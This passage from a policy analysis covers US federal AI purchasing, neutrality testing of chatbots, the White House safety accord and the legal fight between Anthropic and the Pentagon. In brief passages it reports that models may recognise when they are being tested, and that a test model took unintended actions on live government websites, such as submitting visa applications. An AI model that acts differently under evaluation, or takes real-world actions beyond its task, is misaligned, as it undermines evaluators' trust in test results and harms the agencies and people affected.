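Employees in the study also described difficulties with colleagues, suppliers and the public. Many lacked the expertise to judge what a supplier told them about its system, and some suppliers wouldn't disclose information that cities asked for. A city then has to drop the request or go without the product. The sample is small, and cities willing to discuss the subject with researchers are probably more careful than most, so the study can't show how often these problems occur. It does show how a purchase can escape review even where officials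 want one.

Few buyers seem to write demanding terms, judging by the state contracts that Federation of American Scientists researchers classified, which were mostly boilerplate. Very low prices can also weaken the terms buyers do write. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its enterprise chatbot to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer. Under the October clause, the cap on removal costs for a $1 order would be 25 cents. Those first offers expired before the clause took effect, but a developer that gives its product away to win later business loses little from any penalty tied to the price.

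Public bodies don't always report their own systems reliably either. A California law required the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use. In 2025 CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that officials had asked nearly 200 agencies and none had declared one. Yet the state's prisons were using COMPAS, the program that Wisconsin's courts couldn't explain, and its unemployment office had used software to score claims for signs of fraud. The agencies may have read the definition narrowly, for instance by excluding systems where a human makes the final decision. An agency that doesn't recognize a system as high-risk won't ask the supplier for the contract terms meant for high-risk systems.

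### Which terms a buyer can test

| What the supplier promises | How an agency could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a replacement model | Run the same tasks on both models | Whether the contractor really tried, if access fails |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Repeat the same attacks every month | When the supplier first knew |
| Accurate, objective answers | Ask factual and paired political questions | Which data the developer chose, and why |
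| A record of an agent's actions | Compare it with the agency's own logs | Whether the record reflects the model's reasoning |
| No training on government data | Plant unusual phrases and look for them later | Almost everything |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Ask for a deletion record | Whether copies and backups are gone |

Changes in safeguards are among the easiest things to measure, and an agency can detect them without notice from the supplier. If it sends a model the same 1,000 harmful requests each month and the number answered rises from 20 to 60, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The clause lets agencies run automated tests on the system their staff use, which may have different filters and instructions from the version a supplier demonstrates. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for these tests.

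Speakers at the listening session said that models may recognize when they are being tested. An agency can reduce this problem by disguising its questions as ordinary work, perhaps by adapting real requests from its staff. Speakers also objected to secret benchmarks, because a supplier can't easily fix a fault if it doesn't know the question. But publishing the questions would let a developer train its model on them. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring method and a sample of the questions but keep most of them secret, as exam boards do.

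Some commenters preferred to tie the principles to existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI work. A company can earn a certificate by having the right procedures. The certificate would give suppliers more certainty, but an agency couldn't use it to learn how a particular model answers a particular question.

Neutrality is only partly testable. An agency could ask a model to write 400 speeches for each of two parties and count the refusals. If the model refused 10 percent of one party's requests and 12 percent of the other's, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a 10-point gap would need another explanation. That explanation might not be bias, since one party's requests might have called for more false claims. The June draft's ban on intentionally embedding ideology would have been even harder to enforce, because it depended on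 engineers' intent when they chose the training data. The law firm Jones Walker similarly complained that the draft imposed duties that AI systems and their providers' standard terms might be unable to satisfy.

The clause requires the contractor to supply a summary of recorded steps for systems that act on their own, such as which sources the system consulted and which model handled the request. An agency can check parts of this summary against its own files, but the summary is, by the clause's own terms, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". One speaker in July had wanted access to the full reasoning, arguing that a summary could give officials a false sense of security.

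The promises about data are the most valuable to agencies and the hardest to verify from outside. If a phrase planted in government documents turned up in a later model's output, that would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on them. Its absence would prove very little, because models don't reproduce most of their training data. As proof of deletion, the agency gets a written record from the company that did the deleting. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could check more reliably, so the audit right in the European clauses is more useful than another written record.

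Under the October clause, a contractor can demonstrate compliance through flow-down terms (requirements it passes on to its subcontractors), signed statements from those subcontractors and a record of its own checks on them. An agency that buys a model through a cloud company may therefore receive an assurance from the cloud company that rests on another from the developer. If a statement is false, the government can sue for fraud, as it did with MORSECORP over a false security score. But it is far harder to prove that a company lied about making "reasonable efforts", which, unlike a score, are a matter of judgment.

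An agency can avoid these problems of proof by using its right to suspend a model at any time. If it distrusts a supplier's answers, it can stop using the model without showing that the supplier broke any term. The threat of lost business therefore gives even a vague requirement some force. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the October wording still leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the earlier drafts did. Unlike suspension, recovering removal costs requires an agency to terminate the contract for cause, so it needs evidence that could hold up in a dispute.

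## What AI companies changed under official pressure

President Trump signed his order on political neutrality in July 2025, so researchers can now compare models released before the order with more than a year of models released since. Neutrality is a useful test of whether official pressure changes models because outsiders can measure it, for instance by asking a chatbot about abortion or gun control a thousand times.

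### The developers' own bias tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias within four months of the order. Neither company mentioned the order in explaining why.

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* on October 9, 2025. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. All the models did worst on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to users showed any sign of bias.

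Most of this work probably predates the order. OpenAI published *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) eight days before the order, after several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups, and announced in it that the bias project had already begun. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, two weeks after the order, so the order came too late to shape much of its training. But an earlier order, from January 2025, had already called for AI systems "free from ideological bias", so OpenAI may have been responding to the administration's general attitude.

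Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* on November 13, 2025. It tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for one defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect the setup. The choice of grader seems to have mattered less, since GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time.

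Anthropic had been training Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024 and reporting on political bias since February 2025, but the automated test and the latest wording of the system prompt were new. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that both appeared a week before OMB's deadline for telling agencies how to apply the order. In October it was still unclear how a company could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A published score would give a developer something to show a purchasing officer whatever OMB decided. I suspect the order affected the timing of Anthropic's publication more than the way it trained Claude.

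On the ladder of outcomes, publishing a test counts as new paperwork. The new system prompt wording counts as a change to a general product, because it applies to everyone who uses Claude's website. But it doesn't apply automatically to customers who reach the model through a cloud platform, as many agencies do. If the order did lead to the new wording, the change may not have reached some of the officials it was meant for.

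### Model versions before and after the order

Several independent studies have examined whether models changed, which developers' own tests can't settle. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes, using prompts copied from a 2024 study so that the results could be compared. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused to answer far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had.

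In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested many model releases in the same way, asking each model to praise or criticize matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. One score measured whether the model described both sides in similar terms, and the other measured whether it gave each side a helpful answer. A model that refuses everything does well on the first score and badly on the second. The table gives the average of the two scores, where higher is better.

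| Developer | Released before the order | Released after it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 40.4, GPT-4.1 47.2, o3 61.0 | GPT-5 64.7, GPT-5.1 52.1, GPT-5.2 43.0, GPT-5.5 57.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 36.5 | Opus 4.1 44.4, Opus 4.6 48.3, Opus 4.7 51.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.6 |
| xAI | Grok 3 54.4, Grok 4 50.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5, Grok 4.2 60.1, Grok 4.3 48.4 |

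These scores don't improve steadily after July 2025. OpenAI's fell by more than 20 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in the same month as OMB's guidance. Anthropic's rose, but much of the rise came with Opus 4.1, released about two weeks after the order. Tests also rank the same models differently. In OpenAI's own evaluation, o3 showed more bias than GPT-4o, but Phan and colleagues gave o3 a much better score.

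They also tested the easiest remedy, a system prompt. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score for balanced language from 39.3 to 50.8 but cut its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4, so the average barely changed. Training worked much better. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, and its average rose from 36.3 to 78.3, higher than any commercial model they tested. That result is inflated because the training targeted the kinds of fault the test measures, but the model also improved from 82 to 98 percent on a separate test of even-handedness.

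A large developer could therefore probably improve its scores with modest effort. None has come close, which suggests that the order put little pressure on training, as one would expect when agencies accept documents as proof of compliance. Developers may also disagree with this definition of bias.

Studies of models' political leanings have found much the same as Brookings did. *PoliticsBench*, a test published in March 2026, scored eight models from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal) after long role-play conversations. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about -8, which was not significantly different from zero.

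Three months later, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent. The Decoder identified the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and concluded that the campaign against "woke" AI had not yet changed chatbots' lean. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the findings. The Post also limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view, though Gemini usually presented both sides under the same limit.

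### Why Grok is weak evidence for the order

Grok changed more clearly than its rivals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed this identity in small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers toward the user's side whether the user was liberal or conservative, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position barely changed between the two versions, so an ordinary bias score would not have shown the difference.

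Elon Musk's own views are a more likely cause of the changes in Grok than federal purchasing. According to Brookings, Musk apologized in July 2025 for a Grok answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. The next day, before the neutrality order was issued, a new version named low birth rates instead. Favoring conservative users would also be an odd way to comply with an order requiring a neutral tool. Phan and colleagues scored Grok 4.3 at 53 percent for even-handedness on a paired-request test like the one on which Anthropic had scored Grok 4 at 96 percent. The two teams used different settings, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

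### Separating the order from its rivals

Developers also had commercial reasons to make their models more neutral. Two months before the order, Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study of 10,000 Americans in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models and more of them trusted neutral answers. Schaul reports that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. A company could have retrained its model because of this research, even without the order.

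Some officials also applied pressure in the opposite direction. On the day of the order, Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the effort was "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional." A developer that visibly moved to the right might have pleased the administration but lost favor with Congress after the next election.

To isolate the order's effect, a researcher would need to compare developers that sell to the US government with developers that don't, before and after July 2025. Both groups have American users who like neutral answers, but only the first could lose federal contracts. Suppose OpenAI's score rose from 50 to 60 over the period and Mistral's rose from 50 to 57. The order might then explain OpenAI's extra 3 points, but not all 10.

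In the spring 2026 scores, models from companies with much more federal business to lose were no more neutral than the others. DeepSeek's V4 Pro averaged 56.0 and Mistral's Medium 3.5 averaged 57.0, almost the same as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although many American agencies bar DeepSeek's app and Mistral has little federal business. Without scores for older DeepSeek and Mistral models, nobody can say which group improved faster.

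The choice of questions could also help. An American order on government purchasing gives a developer reason to adjust answers about diversity programs or abortion, but not about Catalan independence, one of Timoneda's topics. If a new version changed only on the American questions, and only at companies with federal contracts, that would be much better evidence of the order's influence. The researcher would also have to test the models without their system prompts and compare the government editions with the commercial ones.

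### Government editions

The chatbot editions offered to officials differ from the commercial products mainly in ways other than neutrality, though the neutrality order could in principle have led to a separate, more neutral chatbot for them.

| Edition | Where it runs | How it differs from the commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Gov | On partners' platforms, including classified ones | Refuses less with classified material; looser usage policy; weaker monitoring |
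| OpenAI's ChatGPT for FedRAMP | In a separate government workspace | Fewer features and tighter access, but generally the same family of models |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Mostly in Google's ordinary data centers, with added controls | Government security approvals and controls on staff access |
| xAI's Grok for Government | Through federal purchasing channels, with classified versions planned at launch | Offer of custom models for national security work |

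Claude Gov differs most from Anthropic's commercial model in how it behaves. Anthropic announced it in June 2025, advertising fewer refusals on classified material and better understanding of intelligence documents. The commercial model might decline to summarize an intercepted message about a bomb plot, even when an analyst needs the summary.

There is no public sign that the government models' looser refusals reached ordinary users. Anthropic would have good reason to keep them out of its commercial products, because it is hard to verify a private customer's claim to be an intelligence analyst, whereas users of a classified network are checked before they log in. Changes seem to pass mostly from commercial products to government ones, and agencies get new models at the same time as other customers or later.

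xAI's case is a reminder that government customers don't always use the leverage they have. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI removed the instructions it blamed for them. That was a change to the product everyone gets, made under public outrage within days. The Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million less than a week after the posts.

### Early access and the export order

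Officials have also asked developers for safety measures without attaching them to a contract. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test models before release.

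Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models. The order was formally unrelated to the framework, but it showed every developer what the government could do to a model it was worried about. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

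Suppose the hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue gets a third of its sales from two models, and the government removes them for 19 days, as it did Anthropic's. If none of those customers accepted an older model, the developer would lose about $104 million in profit, nearly as much as the $120 million it makes from government in a whole year. The risk of such a loss gives the developer a much stronger incentive to grant officials a month's early access, which would seem a small concession by comparison.

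After June 12, a developer that shares a model early may believe that the tests are useful, want to please a customer, or fear an export order, and the sharing alone doesn't show which. A refusal with no consequences would be the best evidence that the framework is voluntary, but outsiders can't easily look for one. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not release details of how the framework works.

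### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary; they cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

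The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
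| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check the company's compliance |

The auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date, so a company could hire a firm on December 30, give it little access, and still meet the deadline. Most of the signatories also had staff working on model safety long before the accord, so some may be able to form the required team by renaming an existing one.

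The companies' main collective step in early December was agreeing to these dates. Anthropic had already changed how it tests models, for a different reason. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US agencies, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that one Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that this incident prompted the task force's first "action".

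The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", even though the arrangement was voluntary (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The White House was also considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That prospect gives companies a reason to comply early and influence the eventual rules.

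Other rules push in the same direction. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Four of the accord's six signatories had already committed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which generally expects outside evaluation of the most advanced models. If OpenAI hires an auditor in December, the accord may have affected little beyond the timing. Meta refused to sign the EU code, so its choice of auditor would be better evidence of the accord's effect, particularly if the auditor can examine models before release.

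So far the accord has produced only written commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI to the government, didn't sign it, so they offer a rough comparison with the companies that did. If they hire similar auditors by the spring, customers or insurers probably wanted audits regardless of the accord. If an auditor's finding led a signatory to delay or retrain a model, that would change the product everyone gets.

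### Making contracts depend on a safety review

The accord has no penalty, but the government could create one by refusing to buy from companies that don't complete their audits. Similar proposals are older than the accord. In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to include terms on safety and incident reporting in the contract, but it didn't become law. Brookings likewise recommends thoroughly testing safeguards against political bias before agencies buy a model.

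The strongest argument for a contract condition is that it would replace a vague promise with one an official can check. A purchasing officer could ask for the auditor's report, see which tests the auditor ran, and decline to buy if the report was missing.

The cost to a developer depends on what has to wait for the review. If only the government's copy waits, the developer loses very little, because agencies can keep using the old model for a month. If the condition covers every release, private customers have to wait too. If each new model adds 5 percent to the hypothetical developer's private sales, a month's delay would cost it about $24.5 million in profit. Four releases a year would cost it $98 million, most of what it earns from government. The developer might then stop bidding for government contracts, especially after adding the cost of the reviews themselves. Contracts could still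 protect agencies by delaying only the government's copy, but a condition that protects everyone may be too expensive for them to enforce.

The objection to private assessors in Pentagon certification also applies to the accord, because each developer hires its own auditor. Smaller companies would also find the cost harder to bear than OpenAI would, and agencies could end up with fewer suppliers.

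If officials did the review instead, they could fail a model on safety grounds when their real objection to its developer was political, as the government's treatment of Anthropic suggests. The developer might have trouble proving this if the tests were secret. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. CAISI has the technical staff for such reviews, but it belongs to the same department that ordered Anthropic's models off the market in June.

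## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For two years, the Pentagon used Claude under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both restrictions were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

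Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy location records could use a model to turn them into profiles of everyone in a city. Anthropic therefore didn't consider a promise of lawful use sufficient, because it offers little protection against practices the law doesn't address.

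Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on such uses, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods that national defense needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei refused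 publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Contract terms and model training

The court found that the restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and would probably never have known if an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile Americans.

Deleting the two clauses would not have changed Claude's weights or any refusals it had learned in training. The Pentagon was therefore demanding new contract terms, the second rung of the ladder, from a company that had already built a government edition of Claude for it.

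### Four measures with different reach

The government took four measures against Anthropic within five days. Hegseth took two of them on March 3, one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Measure | What it covered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, February 27 | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Blocked by the California court |
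| Hegseth's contractor boycott, February 27 | Any dealings between military suppliers and Anthropic | Blocked by the California court |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Purchases for sensitive national security systems | Set aside by the California court |
| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | Claude in Pentagon systems, including through contractors | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

Civilian agencies began to comply within hours of the president's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The government's files from before that week contain no record of concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

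On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing the California case, temporarily blocked the first three measures. Anthropic could challenge the fourth only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on April 8 to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, and weighed this against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

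MeriTalk reported that the remaining label stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. An aircraft maker could still use Claude for its payroll or its airliners, but not for a fighter jet it was building for the Air Force.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Elected officials and the commanders who answer to them are supposed to decide how a country fights, within the law. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes some of that decision away from people voters can remove. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said that a company can criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

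The Pentagon also feared Claude might fail when troops depended on it. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. He later said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered an exception to one of their restrictions in December, but only if the Pentagon called for authorization in real time. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack wouldn't have time to wait for the company's approval.

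Michael also cited the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. This made Michael worry that Anthropic might stop its software from working.

A further reason is that a new model could contain a restriction the Pentagon hadn't approved, since nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. The Pentagon might reasonably expect a company that objects to certain uses to train its next model to refuse them.

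The Pentagon could have declined to sign a direct contract with Anthropic, but its contractors were also building Claude into their own products. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers weren't adequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

### Anthropic's answer

In response to the fear of sabotage, Anthropic presented evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government didn't rebut that evidence. Claude doesn't update itself automatically, so any change requires a new model, which the Pentagon can test and reject.

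The government's account then changed. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

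Amodei had told the Pentagon before the measures that Anthropic did not object to the use involving Venezuela. The record doesn't show whether the executive who raised it was worried about the law, ethics, or Claude's ability to do the job.

Amodei's offer to leave is a good reply to concerns about accountability when the military is choosing a new supplier, because a company that turns down a job isn't commanding anyone. The offer is less convincing once the military depends on the product. A dispute over terms could have done real damage during the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude.

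The argument about future models is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon can reject a new version, but if it keeps doing so it will be left with an outdated model. It faces the same problem with every developer, however. To single out Anthropic, it needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than other developers to hide a restriction, and by August the only such reason it still offered was that it did not trust the company.

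### The California judgment

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The central question was whether the government had punished the company for its speech or would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term quietly.

She found that it had retaliated. Anthropic had received security clearances and praise for two years while the restrictions were in place, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The president and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

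The judge also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252. That definition covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. She read this as describing covert attacks, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives they considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any alternatives. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

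Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit had required the government to give notice and a chance to reply unless it could show a particular need for urgency.

She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its technology. Her judgment also leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

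### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome depended heavily on the statute's wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. On that reading, the supplier needn't be an adversary or intend harm. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

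The majority responded to the evidence that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He and Rao had raised similar worries at the May hearing, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

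The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to impose a complete exclusion, since examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. It considered any failure to give earlier notice harmless because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and on June 3 Hegseth had refused to reconsider.

The majority agreed that free speech law protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. That finding is hard to reconcile with the government's position in California, where its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this argument as a concession that accepting the terms would not have been enough for the company to avoid the measures.

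In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean a deliberately subversive and deceptive act, because the verbs around it in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She didn't think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking designation.

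The majority's concern about future versions is reasonable, but its definition of a risk could cover almost any leading developer. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies the user a function, so a developer could qualify if the Pentagon found that a refusal threatened national security. The judges were also inferring how Anthropic might train a model from clauses that had never affected the model's behavior.

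### What the government may still do

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, so both decisions can stand. The Pentagon may choose another supplier, insist on its own terms, and for now use the 2018 act to keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Under the California judgment, officials may not punish criticism by extending an exclusion to the whole government, and they may not order military suppliers to cut all ties with a company. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott.

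Therefore, only the measure that applies to the Pentagon's own systems survives. The courts could most easily reject the boycott, which threatened a much larger share of Anthropic's private revenue.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and it cited the conflict with the California ruling. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the full court sometimes disagrees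 with its panels on this subject.

In April, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary order. At both sides' request, the appeals court in California put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives gave their forecast of multibillion-dollar losses under oath. The chief commercial officer also described deals that were already in trouble in March. One financial company had paused talks over a $15 million contract, and two others wouldn't sign deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will.

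By September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). No itemized public account supports that figure. The deals described in March are much smaller, and a customer that asks for the right to cancel may still sign and stay.

Anthropic's total revenue grew extremely fast, and the government's lawyers cited that growth as evidence that the label had done no harm. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then. The president's directive and the contractor boycott were in force for only 27 days, so later sales reflect the narrower Pentagon exclusion and are weak evidence of what a longer boycott would have done.

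Even a large loss of business might not show in Anthropic's total revenue. Its annualized revenue grew by about $1.5 billion a week in early 2026, so losing customers worth $3 billion a year would have offset only about two weeks of growth.

The dispute also brought in new users. Around the time Claude reached the top of the App Store, Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups and said its free users had increased by more than 60 percent since January. Some of the new users probably came out of sympathy, but Anthropic had also released a new model in early February and advertised during the Super Bowl, so Claude was already becoming better known.

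Consumer support makes up for much less lost business revenue than it appears to. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would need 12.5 million new subscribers to replace $3 billion, and free users pay nothing. The growth in revenue must have come mainly from businesses, whose demand for AI was rising for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic may also have resold any computing capacity that contractors freed when they left, which would hide the lost business in the totals. The separate export-control action in June then disrupted sales.

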